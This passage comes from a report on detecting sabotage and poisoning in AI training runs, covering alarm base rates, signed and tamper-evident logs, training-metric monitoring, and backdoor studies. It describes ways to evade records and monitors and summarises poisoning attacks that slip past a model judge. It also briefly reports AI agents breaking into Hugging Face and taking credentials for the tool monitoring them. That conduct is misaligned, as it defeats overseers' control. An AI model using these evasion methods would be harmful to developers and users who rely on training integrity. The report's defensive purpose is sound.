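Even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because malicious changes are so rare. Suppose that a developer's staff and agents make 100,000 changes to code, data and settings, and that one of them is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms (0.5% of 99,999), along with a 99% chance of one true alarm. The probability that any given alarm is right is

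0.99 / (0.99 + 500) ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%.

The detector is still useful because it reduces 100,000 changes to about 500 and probably keeps the one that matters. At two hours per alarm, investigating all of them would take one person about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year. A company that spends heavily on a training run could afford that.

Recognising the true alarm is harder. An investigator would go through about 250 false alarms on average before reaching it, and by then would have good reason to expect another false one. In the sampling-weight example, the investigator would find a valid login, an approved change and a sensible explanation. If investigators recognised the malicious change only half the time, the overall chance of catching it would fall from 99% to about 50%.

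The more changes there are, the less likely an alarm is to be right. If AI agents raised the total to a million and one was still malicious, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and an alarm would be right about 0.02% of the time. Lowering the false alarm rate helps, but even with 100,000 changes, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless change in 100,000 for an alarm to be at least as likely to be right as wrong.

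Combining signals can achieve this under favourable conditions. Suppose the company adds a second detector that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, and investigates only changes that both flag. The expected number of false alarms falls from 500 to 2.5, while the chance of catching the malicious change falls only from 99% to 98%. An alarm then has about a 28% chance of being correct. If a third detector of the same kind must also flag the change, that chance rises to almost 99%.

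Real detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same events. An engineer who fixes an urgent fault at midnight may set off one alert for an unusual login time and another for a hurried review. If a fifth of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, 100 false alarms remain, and only about 1% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second detector still saves a lot of work, but much less than it would if the two detectors' errors were independent.

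Attackers can also defeat the combination of detectors with an edit that looks ordinary in every log. These figures all assume that each detector catches 99% of malicious changes, which is far too optimistic for such an edit. Suppose each of the three detectors flags the edited sampling weight no more often than it flags a harmless change, 0.5% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all three will flag it about once in eight million attempts. Investigating any change that at least one detector flags would raise the chance of catching the edit to about 1.5%, but would also produce about 1,500 false alarms.

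Combining security logs therefore helps most against an intruder who leaves several unusual traces, such as a build token used on a new machine, a job outside the approved route and a connection to an unknown address. Useful extra evidence about the authorised edit would have to come from outside those logs. The run's measurements might show an unexpected change after the restart, and a reviewer could check whether the weak debugging scores cited in the engineer's explanation exist.

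## Signed records and tamper-evident logs

The source-control entry for the edited sampling weight would help an investigator only if nobody had altered the entry. An intruder with administrator rights could delete it or put another engineer's name on it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can remove, edit or regenerate unprotected training logs after a run without leaving evidence. Cryptography can't prevent these changes, but it can reveal them to anyone who saved a few bytes beforehand, such as a hash of the log.

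### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so someone who has the original file's hash can check whether a file of many terabytes has been changed.

If an attacker can replace both a file and its hash, comparing the two won't reveal the change. Codecov's attacker failed to do this only because the reference hash was stored elsewhere. Digital signatures are another defence. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An attacker would need the private key to make a different file pass this check.

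A valid signature shows who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, therefore treats every signed record as a claim by a named party. The party may claim that a model has a certain hash, was made from certain inputs by a certain process, or achieved a certain test score. If a claim proves false, others can stop trusting whoever signed it.

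Private keys can leak, so the paper favours Sigstore, a service that can issue signing certificates that expire quickly. The paper's example of a leaked key, SolarWinds, is misleading because the company's own build process signed the altered code. It would have signed that code even with a key that lasted ten minutes.

### From commit to released model

A training team can link signed records by including in each one the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs. The table shows one possible chain.

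| Link | What the record holds | A change it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The revision's hash, its author and its approver | A source file edited after approval |
| Container image | The image's hash, and the commit and packages that went into it | A different image under the same name |
| Dataset manifest | A hash for every document, combined into one | An example added, removed or edited |
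| Data order | The seed, the loader's version and a running hash of the batches | Batches repeated or rearranged |
| Job configuration | The final settings, including command-line overrides, and the account that launched the job | An override that never went through review |
| Checkpoint | The hashes of the starting and finishing states, and the steps between them | A swapped checkpoint |
| Released model | One signed list of hashes for all the model's files | Weights replaced before deployment |

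Teams that use Git, the standard version-control program, already have the start of a tamper-evident record. Git computes each revision's identifier from its contents and from the revisions before it, so changing an old revision changes the identifier of every later one. An administrator can still force a branch to point to a rewritten history, but SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for software security, requires teams to block this.

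*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a working design for detecting changes to a dataset. The design hashes each audio sample's identifier, label and files together, then combines all the hashes into one. Changing a single label changes the combined hash, which the training program checks before it loads any data. If the hash is wrong, the program stops. The same design would work for text, with the document's source and the filter version in place of the label. But the hashes only reveal changes made after they are computed. If poisoned documents had already passed the filters, they would be hashed with the rest of the data and the check would not detect them.

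A manifest also does not show how the run used the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that provenance can establish which datasets were eligible, but separate proofs are needed for the batches actually used. Raising the forum posts from 0.4% to 2% of the mix would change the configuration and the data order but not the documents, so the manifest's hash would stay the same. A running hash of the batches would also have recorded the accidental reordering in *No Second Run*, although someone would have needed to know the intended order to recognise it as a fault.

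### A swapped checkpoint

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and signs a record for each stretch. The record for the stretch ending at step 40,000 includes that step's checkpoint hash, which begins with a91f. An attacker who can write to the storage then replaces that checkpoint with one whose hash begins with 7c02. At step 40,312 a chip fails, and the scheduler restarts the run from step 40,000.

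If the launcher hashes the checkpoint and compares it with the record, it finds the mismatch and stops before training on the substitute. If it only records what it loads, the run continues, and the next record starts from 7c02. No earlier record ends with 7c02, so anyone who checks the chain can see that it breaks at step 40,000. Everything after that step is suspect, but the run may be able to resume from the step 39,000 checkpoint if its hash still matches. An automatic check after every restart would reveal the break early and add very little overhead.

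If the attacker edited the old record to contain 7c02, its signature would no longer be valid. With a stolen signing key, the attacker could produce a valid replacement record, which only an independent copy or log could expose. The attacker could also run a genuine job that turns the first checkpoint into the second, but this would leave a record of the code, data and account used.

The timing of checks and signatures also matters. SolarWinds' intruders restored the original source file after each build, and someone could likewise restore the original checkpoint after a run had loaded a substitute. Hashing the stored file the next morning would then find nothing wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it into memory. It also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its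 publication. A signature made only at publication would cover the altered weights.

### SLSA, in-toto and model signing in 2026

Three open projects supply most of the parts for such a chain. One is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of graded requirements for producing software. The current version, 1.2, added requirements for source code to the existing ones for builds (SLSA, 2025).

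SLSA's build level 1 requires only a record of how a package was made. The record may be unsigned, and SLSA calls this level "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so changes made after the build can be detected. To address tampering during the build, level 3 requires the platform to prevent separate builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps. For a training run, this would mean that engineers' code must never have access to the key that signs the checkpoints.

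The source levels begin with version control, then require preserving history and enforcing the organisation's rules, and reach two-person review at level 4. If a team switches off one of these rules, it can claim continuous enforcement of that rule only from a later revision, so a weekend's exemption to speed up a run would be visible in the record.

These levels suit a container image better than a training run, which engineers restart and patch many times. A team would probably have to treat each stretch between restarts as a separate build. Each level also applies to only one build, so an image with a level 3 record can contain packages that have no record at all. March's malicious LiteLLM release could have gone into such an image.

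SLSA recommends writing its records in the format of in-toto, a framework developed at New York University. In-toto also lets a pipeline's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order, so that a verifier can detect a step that was skipped or done by an unauthorised person. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts in-toto, gave the framework its highest maturity rating in April 2025. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes sealed records for AI agents, argues that such frameworks assume a fixed sequence of steps and are poorly suited to agents, whose work branches and is partly random. This limitation will matter more as agents launch more of the jobs.

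Model signing covers the last step, from the model's publisher to its user. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, under a single signature. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its signed Granite models but still labels the feature experimental.

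NVIDIA signs models when it publishes them, so its signatures protect customers against a corrupted download but not against problems from training. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources and hardware details to the format. Google (2025) hopes that signed metadata will eventually automate much of the response to a compromise. A good use for this metadata would be finding every model descended from a bad checkpoint. OpenAI's first search in July 2026 missed one checkpoint from the affected family, and complete records of descent might have made that search a simple query.

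*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a prototype from Intel, comes closer to covering the whole process. It puts a hash of each step's signed record into the record of the next step. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and can sign a statement of which software is running. This makes it harder for the machine's operator to record one program and run another.

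Atlas added less than 8% to training time. At 8%, a 90-day run would take about a week longer, which many developers would refuse to accept. But the tests involved fine-tuning small models, and most of the extra time was spent generating records, so the figure for a large run could be quite different. A more serious limitation was that the protection covered the main processor, while support for GPUs, where the training happens, was still immature.

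Most teams don't keep signed or tamper-evident records. Spoczynski and colleagues note that popular tools for tracking experiments usually store unauthenticated data. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) found in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that provenance tracking was still far from central in machine learning, because it takes work to set up, can slow training and brings few immediate benefits. Their tool records settings, checkpoints and measurements. They also plan to have it capture every console command, which could preserve command-line overrides that source control doesn't record.

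### Logs that show their own history

When records are signed separately, someone can delete the record of an embarrassing job without invalidating the other signatures. In a tamper-evident log, every entry contributes to one hash, so deleting a record changes the hash.

The simplest version is a hash chain. The log's hash after entry *i* is

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ entry *i*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing or deleting entry 5 changes *h*(5) and every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down *h*(1,000) can later rehash the first 1,000 entries and detect a change to any of them. The method is slow for long logs, since confirming a single entry means working through all the later ones too.

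A Merkle tree makes the check much faster. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines this calculation for public logs of website certificates. The log puts a 0 in front of every entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of every pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

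Take a log with eight entries, and write T(1–4) for the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. An auditor who has the root wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies entry 3 and three hashes: T(4), T(1–2) and T(5–8). The auditor then

1. hashes entry 3 and combines the result with T(4) to get T(3–4);
2. combines T(1–2) with T(3–4) to get T(1–4);
3. combines T(1–4) with T(5–8) and compares the result with the root.

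If the root hash the auditor computes matches the log's root hash, entry 3 is in the log exactly as supplied. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with 2^20 entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, which is useful when the others contain trade secrets.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries and it now has eight. Omitting the 0 and 1 prefixes, the old root was H(T(1–4), T(5–6)), and the new one should be H(T(1–4), H(T(5–6), T(7–8))). The operator supplies T(1–4), T(5–6) and T(7–8), and the auditor checks that these hashes produce both roots. If someone had changed entry 3, T(1–4) would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21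 hashes.

Tamper-evident logs are a proven technology. The programming language Go (2019) uses one for its public packages, and Google's *Transparent Logging* explains how to build them for any kind of data. A training team would mainly have to decide what to record and who should check it.

### Witnesses and write-once storage

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log and show each to different people. Each version passes every test because it is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution to other work. *NovaFabric* adopts a solution that requires several independent witnesses to sign each new root before anyone accepts it. A witness signs only if the new root is consistent with the last one it signed, so the operator could maintain a second version only by corrupting enough witnesses.

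A witness needs to see only roots and consistency proofs, which reveal nothing useful about a company's data or methods, so an auditor, a government agency or even a competitor could act as one. If a developer had its log witnessed every hour, a 90-day run would produce 2,160 roots, or about 69 kilobytes. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last witnessed root, which would be up to an hour's worth.

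Witnesses can establish that an entry has changed or vanished, but they can't restore it, so it helps to keep entries in write-once storage, which blocks overwriting and deletion until a set date. In its strictest form, not even an administrator can shorten that period. The two methods work well together because the storage preserves the entries, and the witnessed roots would reveal if someone had bypassed that protection.

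If an engineer accidentally logs a password or someone's medical details to write-once storage, the team cannot remove them until the retention period ends. SLSA allows organisations to erase source history for legal or privacy reasons, but recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person approve the removal and that the organisation log it. A team could avoid much of this problem by putting only hashes in the log and keeping sensitive material in storage that allows deletion.

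A log helps detect tampering only if somebody reads it. Certificate logs let a website's owner notice when an authority has issued a false certificate for the site, though they do not prevent the authority from issuing it. An AI company could similarly notify engineers of every training job and approval recorded under their names. An engineer whose credentials had been stolen might then recognise a job as somebody else's, which automatically comparing hashes could not reveal. But engineers will stop reading these messages if they get 200 a day.

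### Why teams keep fingerprints instead of full states

The most informative record of a training run would be a checkpoint, or copy of its complete state, after every step. A common setup stores about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight used in calculations, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running statistics. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) puts Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1 trillion parameters. With this setup, each checkpoint of a model that size would take up about 14 terabytes.

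| What the team keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| One full state | 14 terabytes |
| A full state after each of 100,000 steps | 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) |
| A full state after every 1,000th step | 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) |
| A 32-byte hash for each of 100,000 steps | 3.2 megabytes |

If those steps took 90 days, each would last about 78 seconds. To save them all, the cluster would have to write 180 gigabytes per second, while the hashes would be small enough to attach to an email.

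Computing the hashes is harder than storing them. If the state is spread evenly over 1,000 machines and each can hash a gigabyte per second, every machine would need 14 seconds to hash its share, or 18% of a 78-second step. Hashing the state once every 100 steps would take less than 0.2% of training time. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists hashing on GPUs or across several machines as possible additions to the model-signing software, which could make more frequent hashing practical.

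Training data is much easier to keep in full. FineWeb, a public collection of web text with 15 trillion tokens, takes up 44 terabytes according to Hohensinner and colleagues, about as much as three of these checkpoints. Any developer with the budget for the run can afford to keep a write-once copy of the exact text it used.

A hash mismatch shows that a checkpoint has changed, but investigators cannot tell from it whether someone planted a backdoor, a disk failed or an engineer harmlessly converted the file to another format. Hashing each part of the checkpoint separately would at least narrow down where the change is. To find out what changed, investigators need a copy of the original, because a hash is too small to reconstruct the file from.

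A team can hash many checkpoints and store only a few. *SciCheck* (2026) combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) into a single Merkle root, then keeps only the segments selected for checking. Because the trainer has already committed to the root, it can't later substitute better-looking checkpoints without being detected. A checker can use the kept segments to re-run those parts of the training.

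### What a valid record can hide

An intruder who controls the machine that produces the records can falsify them while every signature remains genuine. In the checkpoint example, a compromised launcher could load the file that begins with 7c02 but record a91f, and the chain would still be unbroken. Trusted hardware makes this harder, but its signed statement identifies the running software without establishing that it is harmless. If the approved image already contains a malicious package, the hardware will still produce a valid attestation for it.

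An authorised insider can tamper with a training run without falsifying any records. The engineer who raised the share of forum posts followed the normal process, so every record would be correct. The records would still be useful once suspicion arose, because the engineer could not deny the change or alter its date. SLSA suggests that signed build records deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Signed records would be less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence service using a stolen account.

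A log can't prove that every event was recorded, because an inclusion proof only proves that a particular entry exists. Linking the checkpoints reduces the problem, since a missing stretch of training would leave a mismatch between one finishing hash and the next starting hash. But linking does not help if somebody attaches a debugger to the running program and edits the weights in memory at step 40,500. The records for steps 40,000 and 41,000 would contain the true hashes of both checkpoints, so the chain would look intact. Only someone who repeated those 1,000 steps would discover that the recorded code and data don't produce the second checkpoint from the first.

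### The remedies and their costs

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of training data, and consider both areas underdeveloped. Most of the remedies for the failures above prevent any one person or machine from controlling both the run and its records.

Two-person approval is the usual defense against a dishonest insider. At SLSA's source level 4, two trusted people must review and approve the final version of every change to a protected branch. Reviewing 100,000 changes for 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years, so teams will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. Careful review can also miss tampering, and the colleague who approved the sampling weight might well have read it closely and seen nothing wrong. The rule also fails against an intruder who controls two accounts, as the attacker did in LiteLLM's second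 compromise.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two AI agents that approve each other's work do not satisfy level 4. Organisations may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A program that updates package versions may qualify, but a coding agent that follows instructions from whichever engineer is using it probably shouldn't, though exempting it would save a lot of time.

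Independent rebuilds, such as SolarWinds' three separate builds, guard against a compromised builder. SLSA notes that they don't protect against malicious source code or packages, and that the build platforms must be independent. If they run the same pipeline software, one vulnerability could compromise them all. SLSA also says that running several in-house rebuilders would probably be too expensive for makers of closed software. The cost would be small, however, compared with that of a frontier training run.

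Repeating the full training run would double the computing bill, which few projects could afford. Teams can reasonably rebuild the images and regenerate the dataset manifests in full, then re-run only selected parts of the training.

Having separate log administrators guards against one person tampering with a run and then deleting the evidence. Cluster administrators should not be able to delete log entries, and log administrators should not have access to the cluster. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them, so the separation has to cover stored passwords and keys as well as job titles. This requires a second team that is available whenever the run is in progress. The two teams could also collude, although outside witnesses would limit what they could rewrite in the log.

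The developer has to decide whether training continues when the log service fails. Stopping leaves thousands of expensive chips idle during an hour's outage, but continuing means an attacker can crash the log and then tamper during the gap. Numbering the entries and linking the checkpoints would make the gap visible, and the team could treat any training done during it as unverified until someone has re-run it.

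## What loss curves, gradients and checkpoint tests can reveal

Someone who edits a model's weights in memory between two checkpoints can leave every signed record intact, but the edit may still disturb the measurements engineers use to monitor training. Engineers already collect these measurements in most runs, so checking them for tampering takes little extra work. However, faulty chips and poor settings also disturb them, and a narrow backdoor may not disturb them at all.

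### What the measurements are

The loss, or prediction error, of a language model is usually the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 5%, the loss would be about 3.0. During training, the loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

To reduce the loss, the training software calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. Each number shows how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, measures how strongly the latest batch of data pushes the model to change. Throughput is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second. In a checkpoint evaluation, engineers test a checkpoint, for example on exam questions or coding tasks.

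The table shows how these measurements would probably change under different kinds of tampering. Its entries follow from how training works, not from experiments on sabotaged runs. The learning rate is a setting that controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step, and a label is the answer given as correct in a training example.

| Tampering | Loss | Gradient norm | Throughput | Checkpoint evaluation |
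|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weights set to zero or covered in noise | Jumps, then partly recovers | Probably jumps | Unchanged | Drops right after the edit |
| Learning rate far too high | Spikes or climbs | Erratic | Unchanged | Drops |
| Learning rate slightly too low | Falls a little more slowly | Little change | Unchanged | Slightly disappointing |
| Job deliberately slowed | Normal at each step, but behind schedule | Normal | Drops | Normal at each step |
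| Many labels changed to wrong answers | Higher than expected | May rise | Unchanged | Drops on the affected tasks |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | No visible change | No visible change | Unchanged | Normal unless a test contains the trigger |

Crude sabotage is easy to see because the run suddenly gets worse. A slightly wrong learning rate is much harder to recognise, because nobody knows the best value for a new model. Teams can forecast performance from smaller pilot runs, but a result slightly below the forecast may only mean the forecast was too high.

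A saboteur who slows a training run to waste time must trade a longer delay against a higher risk of detection. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. A 1% slowdown could pass for this variation, but it would add less than a day to a 90-day run. To add three weeks, the saboteur would have to slow the run by about 20%, which engineers would notice.

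The edited sampling weight, which raised forum posts from 0.4% to 2% of the training text, would barely change the loss. If the model's loss were 0.5 higher on forum posts than on the other text, the average loss would rise by 0.016 × 0.5, or 0.008. The engineers would also expect some change because they had approved a new data mix. Counting the tokens from each dataset would show the fivefold increase much more clearly. The count would be most useful if somebody had made the change through a command-line override that source control never recorded.

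*SciCheck* found that gradient statistics catch strong reversals of the gradient's signs but miss most weak ones, and that they cannot distinguish fabricated runs from honest runs.

### An interruption every three hours

During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Staff planned 47 of them, for example to update the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

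These figures are from 2024, and reliability varies between clusters, but they show how easily ordinary faults could hide sabotage. If interruptions came independently at Meta's rate, there would be about eight on an average day, and five or eleven would not be unusual. If a saboteur caused one extra crash a day, it would be hard to notice from any single day's count.

Restarts also give an attacker opportunities, because each one loads a checkpoint and a configuration that the attacker could have changed. At the same rate, a 90-day run would restart about 700 times.

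Some restarts follow a loss spike, which *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery for some time. Developers usually restarted such jobs by hand from the last checkpoint. If the spike doesn't come back, a busy team has little reason to investigate.

Training anomalies often have innocent causes. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces occasional loss spikes to a single faulty GPU. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), from the company that accused an intern of sabotage, lists hung jobs, falling performance and unexpected changes in training among the failures that lack a clear signal. Sabotage could also cause any of these problems.

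### When chips return wrong results

Some faulty chips return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to it, or one every nine days. Google estimated that it affected Gemini training every week or two.

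More recent figures are similar. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, presented in 2026, reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. The detection system slowed training by only 0.86%. All these rates include only detected corruption.

Silent corruption is the closest well-measured analogue to subtle tampering, because both change the calculation while the job appears to run normally. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. In pretraining, the loss was nearly identical on both sets of machines, but the weights drifted apart. The corruption changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its norm in any step.

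Faulty machines did more harm during fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. On one question-answering task, the loss spiked on a few of the faulty machines. Most of the affected models recovered, but one whose loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning finished with an accuracy of zero. The other models trained on faulty machines disagreed with the healthy model no more often than a second healthy model did when trained on the same data in a different order. A team that compared only the answers could therefore mistake corruption for an ordinary difference between runs.

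Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026) simulated persistent chip defects in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss. In a pattern they call gradual drift, the loss looked normal throughout, but the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run and scores on two language tests fell. Such small models do poorly on these tests, so some of the fall may be noise.

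The researchers could measure the drift only because they had also trained the same model without the faults. A developer that can afford only one full-length run has no such baseline, and the drifting loss curve looks normal on its own.

The size of a loss spike is also a poor guide to lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine which earlier words influence the next one, barely moved the loss at the time but raised the final loss most. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused larger jumps that soon faded. A team that investigates only large spikes could therefore miss the most harmful changes.

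### Using a repeated step to narrow down the cause

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes loss and gradient norms as noisy and of little help in explaining why two runs diverge, because they combine the results of millions of operations. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into the matrix calculations of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors caused spikes in the loss or the gradient norm, but the researchers conclude that spikes also reveal little about their cause, since ordinary training can produce them too.

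Detection also depends on whether the software logs the gradient's norm before or after clipping. Training programs usually clip the gradient, scaling it down if its norm exceeds a limit. In these experiments the limit was 1, the norm before clipping was normally about 2, and some errors raised it to between 100 and 10^19. A log of only the clipped norm would show 1 in all these cases. If the norm became infinite, clipping reduced the whole gradient to zero and the model learned nothing from that batch.

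Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeat any suspicious step. This slowed training by about 1% and brought the final loss back to normal. Without this method, each injected fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The experiments used a single GPU and far more faults than a real cluster would have, so the benefit in a large run is less certain.

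Repeating a training step could also help investigators tell faulty chips from tampering. A different result the second time probably means a chip made a mistake. If the result is the same, the cause is more likely to be in the data, code or settings, though it may still be accidental. Tampered code makes the same change every time it runs, so a system designed only to find faulty chips would classify the step as sound.

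### An accidental loss of quality at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how long it can take to explain even an accidental fault. The problems were in the systems that serve Claude, the company's AI model, to users. On 5 August, software began sending about 0.8% of requests for one version, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Some users complained about worse answers, but staff struggled to tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback.

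Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model skip the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine change to the way the company distributed requests made the original fault much worse. That fault peaked two days later, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, the company announced on its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. It took only eight days to find and reverse the change that produced foreign characters, perhaps because the symptom was so specific.

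Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores didn't reflect what users were experiencing. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware. The token-selection fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had also been hiding it. The XZ Utils backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, but someone had designed it to do so.

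Detecting a fault that affects few requests requires a very large test. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% when a fault affects the request. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.32 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 250,000 independent questions before the change and as many after it. If the fault affected 16% of requests, they would need about 700 each time.

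A training team would have some advantages over Anthropic's investigators, because it can log every step and has no users' privacy to protect. But it would lack the user reports that Anthropic needed to isolate the faults. A 38-day investigation would take up more than two fifths of a 90-day run, even if nobody tried to obstruct it.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data.

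Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the resulting text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

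The rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The larger models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the training data for each model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
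|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A loss curve would not reveal so little poison. Even if the loss were 10 higher on every poisoned token than on ordinary text, the average over the 13-billion-parameter run would rise by only 0.000016. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the losses of healthy runs differed by roughly a hundred times as much, 0.001 to 0.002, just because the runs started from different random seeds.

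Reading samples of the data would not help much either. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about three million random documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

However, software could easily find these documents. If a team recorded the loss on each document, the pages of random tokens would be among the extreme values. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure its effect during pretraining. An attacker trying to evade filters could use plausible text instead, but the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a more complicated behaviour.

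The finding also doesn't show that the backdoor would survive until release. Souly and colleagues tested a related backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, and found that more training on clean text gradually weakened it. They did not apply the post-training that commercial developers use. The finding is strong evidence that large datasets don't protect a model by diluting the poisoned data, but weaker evidence that an outsider could backdoor a finished product this way.

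### Poison that an informed judge missed

Post-training datasets are small enough for a language model to check every example, but the check may still miss tampering. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, told one model to favour a person, country or religion and to answer a set of ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject or seemed sympathetic to it. Other models trained on the remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a short definition, still acquired the preference.

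The researchers then gave a judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, a full description of the attack, including the favoured subject. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. Removing the flagged examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on pro-Reagan data with a random tenth removed. The figure was still 64% after the judge's filtering and 60% after another model had reworded every answer.

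The judge's poor score is partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers had used GPT-5.1-mini to discard suspicious examples when they made the dataset, so the defence was tested on examples that the same model had already missed three times. This is realistic, because a real attacker could also test poison against a public model, but it doesn't show that a different or stronger judge would fail. Keeping the choice of judge secret would therefore probably help against outsiders.

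The attack also requires much more control over the data than Souly and colleagues' backdoor. By default, every example was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. An attacker who controlled a few hundred examples in a large mixed dataset would probably fail. A data vendor that supplied a whole dataset, or an employee who generated one, could carry out the attack.

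### Testing checkpoints for hidden behaviour

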